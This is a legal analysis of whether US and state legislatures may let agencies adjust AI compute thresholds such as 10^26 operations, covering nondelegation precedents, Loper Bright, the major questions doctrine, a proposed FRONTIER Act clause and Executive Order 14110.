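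## Whether a US legislature may give the number to an agency

An American agency can change a compute threshold in a statute only if the legislature has given it that power. The nondelegation doctrine limits how much power a legislature may give an agency. Congress may not hand over its lawmaking power, which Article I of the Constitution reserves to it, but it may let an agency work out how to carry out a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.

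The nondelegation doctrine is unlikely to prevent Congress from letting an agency adjust a compute threshold. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes under it, both in 1935. One let the President ban shipments of certain oil without saying when he should. The other let him approve codes of conduct for whole industries with almost no standards. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case comment in the Harvard Law Review, calls the doctrine "remarkably lax". Several delegations the Court has upheld let officials adjust a number or a list, much as they would adjust a compute threshold.

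### Tariffs, drugs and clean air

The phrase "intelligible principle" comes from J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States (1928). The Tariff Act of 1922 set import duties but told the President to change any duty that did not equalise production costs between the United States and its main competitor. He could raise or lower a duty by up to 50% after the Tariff Commission had investigated. President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide, an industrial chemical, from four cents a pound to six, and an importer sued. The Court unanimously upheld the increase because Congress had chosen the policy and the President only had to find the rate that carried it out.

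In Touby v. United States (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add a drug to the schedules of controlled substances, which made it a crime to manufacture or sell the drug. Congress passed the law because underground chemists were slightly altering illegal drugs to escape the schedules, and the ordinary process for adding a drug took 6 to 12 months. The Attorney General had to find an "imminent hazard to the public safety", consider the drug's history of abuse and its risk to health, and give 30 days' notice. The listing lasted a year, with a possible extension of six months. The Court did not decide whether Congress must give stricter guidance when it delegates power to define crimes, because this statute gave enough either way.

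Whitman v. American Trucking Associations (2001) concerned a numerical limit on air pollution. The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with a margin of safety. In 1997 the EPA replaced its ozone limit of 0.12 parts per million over one hour with 0.08 over eight hours. A lower court objected that the agency had no principle for deciding how much pollution was too much. All nine justices rejected that objection. The Court read the Act as requiring a limit neither stricter nor looser than necessary, and held that Congress did not have to supply a formula for finding it.

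In Whitman, the Court also said that Congress need not tell the EPA how to define "country elevators", small grain stores that are exempt from certain emission rules, but must give it substantial guidance on standards that affect the whole economy. A compute threshold falls somewhere between the two. It is a technical definition that covers few companies, but those companies are among the largest in the economy and their duties are costly. A careful drafter would assume that the threshold needs substantial guidance.

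### The revival that did not come

In Gundy v. United States (2019), the Court came closer to tightening the nondelegation doctrine. Congress had created a national registration scheme for sex offenders and let the Attorney General decide how it applied to the more than half a million people convicted before the law passed. The Court upheld that power five to three, with Justice Kavanaugh not taking part. Justice Kagan wrote for four justices, who read the statute as requiring the Attorney General to register these people as soon as feasible. Justice Alito cast the fifth vote but said he would be willing to reconsider the doctrine.

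Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas. He would require Congress to make the policy decisions whenever it regulates private conduct. An agency could then fill in details or determine facts that Congress had made a condition of the rule. In his view, the statute in Gundy failed this test because it gave the Attorney General no criteria for deciding which earlier offenders had to register.

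Six years later, Roberts and Kavanaugh joined a majority that kept the old test. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the disputed number was a charge on telephone companies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the money to subsidise service for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. It recalculates the charge every quarter:

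contribution factor = projected cost of the subsidies ÷ projected revenue of the companies

For the first quarter of 2022 the factor was 25.2%, so a company expecting $100 million in revenue owed $25.2 million. The statute sets no maximum and requires only that the contributions be "sufficient" to support the programmes. Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, asked for a factor of 0% and then sued. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled in its favour and called the charge a "misbegotten tax", according to SCOTUSblog, but the Supreme Court reversed six to three.

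Consumers' Research argued that Congress must set a cap or a rate when it lets an agency raise money. Justice Kagan's majority opinion rejected this, reasoning that a law letting the FCC collect any sum up to $5 trillion would contain a number but hardly limit the agency. The statute's word "sufficient" limits the FCC much more tightly because it rules out collecting too little or too much. By the same reasoning, a statute that let an agency choose any training compute threshold between 10^20 and 10^30 operations, with no further guidance, would be more vulnerable to a nondelegation challenge than one that gave no range but told the agency to cover models able to cause specified harms.

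The majority also accepted a standard that changes with technology. The statute describes universal service as an "evolving level" of service, which the challengers read as permission for the FCC to redefine it at will. The Court answered that a fixed definition, such as a landline in every home, would have become obsolete long ago, and that the FCC still had to apply the same criteria each time. This part of the judgment is probably the most useful to anyone defending an adjustable compute threshold.

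An agency may rely on outside experts for the figures as long as it makes the decision itself. A private company prepares the FCC's projections, and the Court accepted this because the company only advises. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), by contrast, the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. Congress could therefore let an agency consult a research group's estimates of training compute, but a statute that made the group's figure binding would be at much greater risk of being struck down.

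The doctrine could still change. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, reviews the 2025 opinions and argues that no precedent prevents the Court from striking down another statute. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, predicts that lower courts will develop two principles that all three main opinions emphasised: broader powers need more guidance, and courts should read a phrase in the context of the whole statute. Both principles would favour upholding a narrow power over one number in a detailed law.

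### The words that guide the Under Secretary

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security increase the threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation. It would give the same power over the revenue and spending tests that identify "large" and "very large" developers. The Under Secretary would have to review all these figures at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase was warranted. No increase could take effect until 180 days after the final rule was published.

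The guidance is in paragraph 2, which draws on definitions elsewhere in the bill. The table shows what each part of the wording contributes.

| Wording in the bill | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Thresholds must "encompass" models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and "not encompass" those that do not | The policy, with a limit in each direction |
| "Catastrophic risk" | The harm that counts: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind |
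| "Best calculated to ensure" | How closely the figure must fit the policy |
| Algorithmic and hardware efficiency, development costs, inflation and the effect on certain regulated entities | The evidence to consider |
| "Increase" | The outer boundary: never below 10^26 |

The first two rows supply most of the intelligible principle. They give the Under Secretary a purpose for the threshold, and a court can check whether a new figure serves it. The requirement to cover dangerous models without covering harmless ones limits the agency much as "requisite" did in Whitman and "sufficient" did in the FCC case. The listed kinds of incident narrow the agency's discretion further. They include helping to create or release a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and escaping the developer's control.

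The chance that the Court would strike down section 3(f) under its current test is probably below 5%. A challenger could object that no figure meets both halves of the requirement, because any threshold will cover some harmless models and may miss some dangerous ones, so the Under Secretary has to decide which error matters more. But the words "best calculated" allow an imperfect fit, and the Court has long let agencies make some policy judgements of this kind. The EPA had to make a similar choice when it decided how much ozone was safe.

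Another objection is that only Congress can amend a statute, while section 3(f) lets an official replace a number Congress enacted. In Clinton v. City of New York (1998), the Court struck down a law that let the President cancel individual spending items and tax breaks after signing them. But the Court distinguished older tariff laws, under which the President changed duties when conditions changed, because he was carrying out Congress's policy rather than rejecting it. Section 3(f) resembles the tariff laws because an increase would depend on later developments in cost and efficiency and would have to serve the aim Congress set.

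Kavanaugh suggested in a separate opinion in the FCC case that delegations to independent agencies, whose leaders the President cannot freely remove, raise greater concerns. That would not help a challenger here, because the Under Secretary would report to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the President can dismiss.

### Whether it would survive Gorsuch's test

Gorsuch's test is harder to pass because it depends on who made the policy decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would make most of the important policy decisions by defining catastrophic risk, setting out the developers' duties and choosing the starting figure. The Under Secretary would then determine which models no longer belong in the class. That is close to fact-finding, like the President's comparison of production costs in Hampton.

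Touby, the drug-scheduling case, also supports the delegation in section 3(f). Gorsuch wrote in Gundy that Touby may have begun to point the Court back towards the right questions, because the statute required specific findings against stated criteria. Section 3(f) also has criteria, and its consequences are milder because the Under Secretary could only release developers from duties that Congress had imposed, whereas the Attorney General in Touby could make lawful conduct a crime.

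The weakest part of the clause is the instruction to consider the effect on regulated entities. It invites the Under Secretary to weigh compliance costs against safety, which looks more like a policy decision than a factual finding. The definition of catastrophic risk also depends on whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", and reasonable experts could disagree about that for the same model.

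The clause would probably survive; I put the chance at about 70%. A version that let the Under Secretary lower the threshold under the same criteria would have about an even chance, because it would let an official impose duties on developers whom Congress had left out. Congress could improve the odds of either version by deleting the effect on regulated entities from the criteria and requiring a published finding about the capabilities of models near the proposed figure.

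Section 3(f) may never face such a challenge. If a court struck it down, the threshold would normally stay at 10^26, so a developer would lose its chance of an exemption and gain nothing. Those with a reason to object would be people who thought an increase had exempted a dangerous model, and they would struggle to show the concrete injury that federal courts require.

A valid delegation does not remove every legal obstacle. *The Administrative State* (2025), a paper by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the intelligible-principle test may remain in place but give agencies little support. Since Loper Bright (2024), courts have decided for themselves what power a statute gives an agency, and the major questions doctrine makes them reluctant to read vague words as granting sweeping power.

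### What an upward-only power cannot do

A power only to raise the threshold can remove models from the regulated class but cannot add any. As chips get cheaper and ordinary models pass 10^26 operations, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold to exempt them. But if better algorithms produced dangerous models below that figure, the Under Secretary could not lower it to cover them.

At the rate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model with about 1.6 × 10^25 operations by the first two-year review. If the original model presented a catastrophic risk, the new one probably would too, but it would be below the threshold. The Under Secretary would be directed to cover this model under paragraph 2 but would have no power to do so under paragraph 1.

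This makes the criteria's reference to algorithmic efficiency rather odd. Better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower a threshold, so under section 3(f) they could only justify refusing an increase or making it smaller.

The bill does not make clear whether an Under Secretary could reverse an increase. If one Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and a successor thought this was a mistake, the successor could argue that 5 × 10^26 is still an increase over the 10^26 "specified" in the statute. Federal law also defines rulemaking to include repealing a rule, which supports at least a return to 10^26. A developer would reply that the clause authorises only increases, and that the two-year review covers only whether an increase is warranted. The successor has the better argument, because Congress chose 10^26 and a return to it would not cover anyone Congress had left out. Congress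 could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill that says whether increases can be reversed.

Section 3(d) might also widen coverage. It requires the Under Secretary to define when a change to a model counts as a "substantial modification", and the compute used for such modifications counts towards the total. A broad definition could push a model just below the 10^26 threshold over it. The effect would be small, because the bill already counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately.

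The 180-day delay also fits poorly with a power only to raise the threshold. Regulators usually delay a rule to give companies time to comply, but raising the threshold would only end duties. A developer that the increase would exempt would have to keep complying for about six months after the final rule. It would also remain liable for earlier violations, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, because the increase would apply only to obligations arising after it took effect.

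The Constitution does not require Congress to limit the agency to raising the threshold. The statute in Hampton let the President raise or lower tariffs, and the one in Touby let the Attorney General add drugs to the schedules. Congress could let an agency choose any threshold between 10^25 and 10^27 under the criteria already in section 3(f), and this would almost certainly pass the Supreme Court's current test. Allowing only increases is therefore a political choice. It reassures developers that no official can extend the law to them, but it means that only Congress can respond to cheaper dangerous models.

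Congress could not add the EU's safeguard, under which either the Parliament or the Council can block a change. In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that one house of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision alone; both houses must pass a measure and present it to the President. Congress could instead require its own approval before a change takes effect, as the 2025 bill on the Energy Department would. That avoids the nondelegation problem, but the agency could then only propose changes.

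### The June draft, the July bill and its errors

The sponsors began with a broader draft that had no upward-only power. They published it on 4 June 2026 to gather feedback, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). In that draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the director of a federal AI standards centre had only the advisory role described earlier. The Commerce Secretary could make rules on "thresholds" for assessing catastrophic risk, but these concerned how covered developers evaluate their models. The frontier transparency section would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, so legislators would soon have had to revisit the number.

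The July bill strengthened the agency's power to raise the threshold but weakened the case for lowering it. Under the June draft, the director could have told Congress that 10^26 was too high. The annual report in section 4 of the FRONTIER Act covers only safety incidents, and the two-year review covers only increases. An Under Secretary could still tell Congress that the threshold is too high, but neither provision requires it.

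The 22 July version of the bill also has a drafting error. Section 3(f) refers to subsections (k), (l), (o) and (v) of section 2, but the definitions there are numbered. The US House text seems to keep references from a version with lettered definitions, because each letter's place in the alphabet matches the right number. For example, l is the twelfth letter, and "frontier model" is definition 12. A court would almost certainly read the references that way. Still, the error is in the clause that defines the agency's power, so it gives challengers an argument that Congress could easily remove by correcting the references.

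The threshold appears in the bill with what looks like a multiplication sign, as ten times 26. Read literally, that is 260 operations, which would cover every foundation model. No court would accept that reading, given the bill's title and purpose.

The bill is now H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, no action since the July referral to committee and no Senate companion. The nearest Senate proposal, the 2025 bill mentioned above from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, works quite differently. The sponsors of H.R. 9925 want uniform national rules instead of a patchwork of state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. If the bill also displaced state laws on smaller models, the states could not fill the gap left by a power only to raise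 the threshold.

### What state constitutions require

The federal nondelegation doctrine does not bind state legislatures, but state courts have developed their own versions. California, New York and Illinois could each give an agency power over the 10^26 figure now in their statutes, though the wording of the delegation would need to meet a different test in each state.

California's leading case, Kugler v. Yocum (1968), also concerned a number that would change over time. Firefighters in the city of Alhambra proposed a local law that would pay them at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid theirs. The California Supreme Court held that this was not an unlawful delegation. Legislators must resolve the "truly fundamental issues" and provide a way to ensure that others carry out their policy. The proposal met both requirements because its policy was parity with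 neighbouring firefighters, and Los Angeles's own reasons not to overpay served as a safeguard.

An agency power over the compute threshold would probably pass this test if the statute stated its aim and included safeguards. The five factors that California's Department of Technology must already consider would provide much of the guidance, and formal rulemaking and court review would provide the safeguards. California might also tie its threshold to a federal one, as the firefighters tied their pay to pay in Los Angeles. That would be less certain to pass, because in older decisions California courts were wary of statutes that adopt another government's future laws.

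New York's courts focus more on what the agency does with its power. In Boreali v. Axelrod (1987), the state's Public Health Council had used its general power over public health to restrict smoking in many indoor public places. The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, accepted the statute but struck down the rules because the council had weighed economic interests against health, written a policy from scratch, acted where legislators had repeatedly failed to agree, and used little technical expertise.

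The court applied the same approach to a numerical limit in 2014, when it struck down New York City's 16-ounce cap on containers of sugary drinks. The city's Board of Health had chosen the number under a broad health power, without specific instructions from legislators. An office that set a compute threshold under a general power to implement an AI law would face the same objection. New York's legislature would need to delegate the threshold expressly and say how the office should balance safety against cost. Evidence of the office's technical expertise would also help, especially because the office sits inside the state's financial regulator.

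Illinois's test applies most directly to a compute threshold. In Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co. (1977), the state's Supreme Court upheld a law that let the insurance director write a standard fire policy for all insurers. The court held that the legislature must identify the people and activities potentially subject to regulation, the harm it wants to prevent, and the general means available to the agency. The legislature could easily state the harm and the means, since Illinois law already refers to catastrophic risk and lists developers' duties.

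The first requirement is harder to meet because the threshold itself determines who is regulated. The word "potentially" gives the legislature a way to meet it. The legislature could name developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^25 operations as the group that might be covered, then let the agency choose a threshold at or above that figure. Every developer that might be regulated could then find itself in the statute, and the agency could still lower or raise the threshold from 10^26.

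## How far a US agency may go when the statute is silent or narrow

Even when the Constitution allows Congress to give an agency power over a compute threshold, a court has to decide how much power a particular statute gives. The statute may set a number with no provision for changing it, let the agency "modify" or "update" the number, or leave "frontier model" undefined.

### Replacing a number that Congress wrote

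The closest precedent is the Supreme Court's decision in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014). The Clean Air Act requires permits for factories and other fixed sources that can emit more than 100 or 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", thresholds that suit pollutants such as sulphur dioxide. After the EPA began to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, it concluded that the permit rules covered greenhouse gases too. Ordinary hotels, shops and office buildings emit far more than 250 tons of carbon dioxide a year.

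The EPA estimated that the number of sources needing operating permits would rise from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million, and the annual cost of administering the permits from $62 million to $21 billion. The EPA thought Congress could not have wanted this, so it wrote its own threshold of 100,000 tons for greenhouse gases, up to 1,000 times the statutory figure.

The Court rejected the new threshold by five votes to four. Justice Scalia wrote that an agency may not rewrite "unambiguous statutory terms", and that a precise number is among the least ambiguous terms. He added that an agency short of resources may change its own conduct, "but it cannot change the law". The EPA's rule went beyond deciding whom to pursue first, because it declared that small sources without permits were acting lawfully, which protected them from lawsuits by private citizens and penalties of up to $37,500 a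 day.

Suppose a federal AI law sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and gives an agency general power to make rules, but has no clause on updating the number. The agency finds that 200 models exceed the threshold, most of them ordinary, and issues a rule raising it to 10^27. The agency's best argument is that applying the original number literally now defeats the law's purpose. In 2014, four dissenting justices, led by Justice Breyer, accepted a similar argument and would have read an unstated exception into the Clean Air Act for sources too small to regulate sensibly.

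The AI agency would have a weaker case than the EPA had, because supervising 200 models is a small task compared with issuing 6.1 million permits. The EPA's old numbers also did not fit the pollutant it was regulating, whereas Congress would have chosen 10^26 for exactly this kind of model. A court would almost certainly (about 97%) strike down the new figure, and would treat a reduction to 10^25 the same way.

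The agency would still have some freedom to interpret the terms that determine which models the threshold covers. The Supreme Court held that the EPA should have read "any air pollutant" more narrowly, as it already did elsewhere in the Act. An AI agency could similarly argue that a weather-forecasting model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is not a "foundation model" because its training data is not broad, but it could not argue this about a general chatbot.

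The EPA also kept most of the coverage it wanted under another provision. The Court ruled seven to two that it could require greenhouse-gas controls at facilities that already needed permits for other pollutants. Those facilities produced about 83% of greenhouse-gas emissions from fixed sources, and the extra sources in the first stages of the EPA's plan would have added only 3%. An AI agency with power over the content of safety reports might likewise let developers of older models file shorter ones, while still treating those developers as covered by the law.

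The Court also allowed the EPA to ignore trivial amounts of greenhouse gas, if it properly justified the cutoff. On that reasoning, an AI agency could probably disregard a fine-tuning run of 10^20 operations on a model trained with 2 × 10^26, since the run adds less than a millionth to the total, but it could not treat all the training of a 3 × 10^26-operation model as trivial.

### "Modify", "adjust" and "update"

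MCI v. AT&T (1994) concerned a law that required telephone companies to file their rates with the FCC but let the FCC "modify any requirement" of the filing section. As competition grew, the FCC made filing optional for every long-distance company except AT&T, the dominant one. The Supreme Court held, five to three, that this exceeded the FCC's power to modify. Almost every dictionary defined "modify" as to make moderate or minor changes, and the FCC relied on the one dictionary that also included fundamental change.

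Whether a change is moderate depends partly on how important the changed provision is to the law. The Court called rate filing the heart of this part of the Act, because customers and competitors needed the published rates to challenge unfair ones. It held that removing the filing duty for companies serving 40% of customers was much too extensive to be a modification. The statute also barred the FCC from extending a 120-day notice period, and it would have been strange for Congress to forbid that small change while allowing the FCC to abolish filing for nearly every company.

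In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court used the same reasoning to strike down President Biden's plan to cancel student debt. A 2003 law let the Education Secretary "waive or modify" student-aid rules in a national emergency. The Secretary relied on it to try to cancel about $430 billion of debt for some 43 million borrowers. Six justices held that "modify" allowed only modest adjustments. They held that the power to "waive" did not cover the plan either, because the plan went beyond lifting existing requirements and created a new programme with its own income limits and forgiveness amounts.

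Courts have sometimes read "adjust" more broadly. In 1976 the Supreme Court allowed the President to charge licence fees on imported oil under a power to "adjust the imports" of goods that threatened national security. The Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) attributes that result to the surrounding text, which mentioned duties and gave the President broad discretion. A bare power to "adjust the number of operations" applies to something much narrower than imports.

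A power to "update" probably limits the reason for a change more than its size. If the leading developers use 20 times as much compute as they did when Congress set the threshold, a twentyfold increase could be an update. The word would give less support to an agency that thinks Congress picked the wrong number, because nothing has gone out of date. "Set" or "define" would give an agency more freedom than any of these verbs, since neither implies that the old figure is a starting point.

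### Terms that the statute leaves open

Under the doctrine from the 1984 *Chevron* case, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best. They may consider the agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it, but they need not follow it.

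The change matters most when a statute uses a technical term without settling its limits. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives the example of "small electric motor", a term in federal energy law. In 2010 the Energy Department defined it to include motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were too powerful to count as small. In 2011 a federal court found the statute unclear and accepted the department's definition as reasonable. A court today would compare the two definitions and choose the one more faithful to the statute, unless it found that Congress had left the choice to the department.

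This problem would be harder if a law regulated "frontier models" without giving a number. A judge could not derive 10^26 rather than 5 × 10^25 from the word "frontier", so a court might decide only whether the model before it was at the frontier and treat the agency's figure as an informed opinion. Developers then could not tell before training whether the law would apply.

The same difficulty could arise if Congress copied the performance test in California's May 2024 bill, which compared new models with a 10^26-operation model from 2024. An agency could publish its estimate of the compute needed to match that model, such as 6 × 10^24 operations in 2027. But unless the law let the agency set a binding number, a developer that used 7 × 10^24 operations could still ask a court to find that its model performed worse than the 2024 model.

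Congress can avoid the problem by expressly letting the agency define the term. Loper Bright gives the example of a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as defined by the regulator's rules. With wording like that, a court checks whether the agency stayed within its power and reasoned properly, but does not choose the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* notes that this review of an agency's policy choices remains deferential.

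Whether a court will find such a power in looser language is less clear. Loper Bright also mentions statutes that let an agency "fill up the details", or that use flexible words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable". Hickman and Wildermuth (2025) report that some readers saw more room for agencies in these passages than in the rest of the opinion. A post on Notice & Comment finds little guidance in the cases and statutes that the Court cited in those passages. An agency with only a general power to implement a law should therefore expect a dispute over whether it may set a binding compute figure at all.

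### When a court demands clear authorization

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance must show "clear congressional authorization", not just a plausible reading of its statute. The Supreme Court first used the doctrine's name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The EPA had set emission limits for existing power plants that assumed a national shift from coal to cleaner sources, relying on its power to identify the "best system of emission reduction". According to the O'Neill Institute's *Unpacking West Virginia v. EPA and Its Impact on Health Policy*, the Court regarded the provision as vague, rarely used and ancillary, and held that the word "system" was not clear enough to authorise such a policy.

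In 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on nearly all imports under a 1977 emergency law that lets the President "regulate" importation. On 20 February 2026, in Learning Resources, the Supreme Court held six to three that the law does not authorise tariffs. All six justices in the majority agreed that a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax, and that Congress says so expressly when it delegates the power to impose tariffs.

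Only three of the six justices in the majority, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented. Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, an exception that Roberts rejected for tariffs.

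Ronald Levin concludes in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the doctrine may matter less in future than once seemed likely. He notes that Barrett now treats it as part of ordinary interpretation, and that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have decided differently without it. His reading of the tariff case is fair, but it may understate the risk to a domestic AI rule. The three dissenters objected to using the doctrine in foreign affairs, but all of them have voted to apply it to domestic agencies. Six current justices could therefore still require an AI regulator to show clear authorization.

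The law is less certain for an AI rule that rests on national security. Kristen Eichensehr argues that the Supreme Court's fractured opinions leave open whether or how it will use the major questions doctrine in later foreign-affairs cases (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Eichensehr on the Major Questions Doctrine, Exceptions, and Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

A routine change to a compute threshold would probably not be a major question. In Learning Resources, the plurality compared the tariffs' effects, which the government put in the trillions of dollars, with $430 billion in the student-loan case and nearly $50 billion in a case about evictions. Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents cost developers far less. The agency's claim of authority would also be less surprising under a new law, because the Court has been most suspicious when an agency first claims a large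 power under a statute it has used for decades.

### Adding a capability test

Suppose Congress writes a definition with an initial threshold of 10^26 operations and lets the Commerce Department "adjust the number of operations." A few years later, models trained with less compute than that can help amateurs make biological weapons. The department keeps the threshold but adds a second test that covers any model with that ability, regardless of training compute.

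The department would argue that Congress used compute only as a proxy for dangerous capabilities, that the proxy has stopped working, and that the new test serves the law's purpose better than any number could. It could add that the power to adjust the threshold shows Congress expected the technology to change.

The objection is that Congress gave the department control over a number of operations, and the capability test would instead add a second way for the law to cover a model. In *Nebraska*, the Court held that a power to modify existing rules did not authorize new and substantially different ones. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* likewise warns that a power to update compute thresholds might not let an agency consider other factors after a technological breakthrough.

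The department would have about a 90% chance of losing. It could still use capability tests as evidence for where to set the compute threshold. If tests found the dangerous ability in most models above 3 × 10^25 operations but in few below, the department could lower the threshold to that level. The new threshold would still miss an unusually efficient model trained with 10^24 operations. The department could cover that model only if Congress let it define frontier models by "training compute, capabilities or both".

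### Turning technical conditions into a licence

Biden's executive order required the Commerce Department to define and update the "technical conditions" for models subject to the order's reporting requirements. Suppose Congress puts that phrase in a statute that requires only reporting. The department then announces that one technical condition of training a frontier model is a government licence, granted only after safety tests.

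In the department's favour, "conditions" can mean requirements, and passing a safety test is a technical requirement. Reports are also of little use if the government cannot act on them before a dangerous model exists.

The department would almost certainly lose (about 95%), and most of the current justices could agree on the result. On an ordinary reading, the conditions identify which models a developer must report and do not create a new duty. That reading would probably satisfy Kagan without the major questions doctrine. Justices who use the doctrine would add that a licence lets officials stop the largest AI companies from releasing their main products, a power that Congress would not grant in a phrase about technical conditions. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour approval of models before release, but they too conclude that it would require new legislation from Congress.

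The result could be different if Congress itself created the licence. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency set the technical conditions for counting as a frontier model. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability threshold to cover a new kind of AI system that needs little training compute.

Here the agency has a good argument. Congress chose licensing and expressly left the definition to the agency, and a test score is a technical condition in the ordinary sense of the term. A challenger would reply that the agency is extending licensing to a new part of the industry, using a less objective measure, after ten years of treating its power as a power over compute, and a court sceptical of regulation might agree. The agency has perhaps a 60% chance of winning, and its chances would improve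 if it had stated in its first rule that it might later use capability tests.

### A tenfold increase that frees most developers

Suppose 25 developers have models above 10^26 operations, but only five have models above 10^27. An agency that raises the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 would exempt 80% of the firms that Congress originally regulated.

A challenger would rely on MCI, in which the Supreme Court rejected the FCC's decision to exempt every long-distance company but one from filing tariffs. The agency could not respond that the major questions doctrine protects companies only from new burdens, because the Court applied the doctrine to debt relief in Nebraska and said there was no exception for granting benefits.

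The agency's best reply is that a threshold exists to separate covered developers from the rest, so Congress must have expected some firms to leave the regulated class when it gave the agency power over the number. In MCI, by contrast, the FCC had power to modify the filing rules and used it to remove the central duty for most companies. A tenfold change is also not extreme for training compute, since the American thresholds are already ten times the EU's.

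The share of firms is probably the wrong measure for a safety law. The law still serves its main purpose if the five remaining developers make all the models capable of causing a catastrophe, but if several of the 20 exempted developers also have such models, the agency has removed the duties where they matter most.

The verb in the statute could decide a close case. A power to "increase" the threshold, with criteria like those in the FRONTIER Act, clearly authorises some large changes, and a well-supported tenfold increase would have about an 85% chance of surviving a court challenge. Under a bare power to "modify" the threshold, the chance falls to perhaps 60%, because the challenger could argue that "modify" allows only moderate changes and that a change affecting four in five developers is not moderate. An increase that left no model covered would fail under either wording, as it would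 in the EU.

Such a challenge could come from a company that the agency left under regulation. AT&T brought the MCI case because its competitors no longer had to file their rates. One of the five AI developers still under regulation could argue that exempted rivals can now release models sooner or at lower cost. In Biden v. Nebraska, Missouri could challenge student debt relief because a loan company it had created stood to lose about $44 million a year in fees. A developer still under regulation that had evidence of lost sales would therefore have a better chance of getting into court than a safety group worried about an exempted model.

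## Thresholds set by executive order and by export-control rules

American presidents have also set computing limits without a new AI statute, using powers Congress granted for other purposes. President Biden based the first 10^26 threshold on the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used export-control law since the 1990s to limit which computers and chips companies may sell abroad, and it has changed those limits far more often than a legislature could.

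### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected the models' weights and how the models performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity.

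The order left the Secretary to define and regularly update the technical conditions for these reports, in consultation with the heads of three other departments and the Director of National Intelligence. It gave no criteria for choosing a figure, and the Secretary could move it in either direction. Until the Secretary acted, three placeholders applied:

- more than 10^26 operations to train any model
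- more than 10^23 operations to train a model mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA
- a maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections

Biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so nearly all of them would have fallen below a threshold of 10^26 operations. By April 2024, one biological model appeared to exceed 10^23 operations, according to Heim.

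The cluster limit suited large general-purpose models better than biological ones. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second needs about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster a hundredth as fast could perform 10^23 operations in 28 hours. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, although the developer of a biological model trained on it would have had to report the model.

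The order also used the 10^26 threshold for foreign customers of American cloud companies. It directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring these companies to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. This part relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law used to impose the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in Learning Resources. BIS proposed the rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when Biden left office.

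### The Defense Production Act as a legal basis

The order relied on the Defense Production Act to require the developers' reports. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the President could direct industry to supply the military. Section 705 lets the President demand information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, and it expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

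The government had a reasonable argument under section 705. The military buys AI and needs to know whether its suppliers can keep their models secure and reliable. BIS had also used the section for decades to send compulsory surveys to industries such as shipbuilding and semiconductors.

Critics, including Republican members of Congress, objected that the Act concerns production and does not let the President supervise a commercial technology. The order required reports "on an ongoing basis" about safety tests on products sold mainly to civilians, whereas a survey collects facts for a study and then ends. Under the government's reading, a president could demand similar reports from almost any industry whose products have some military use.

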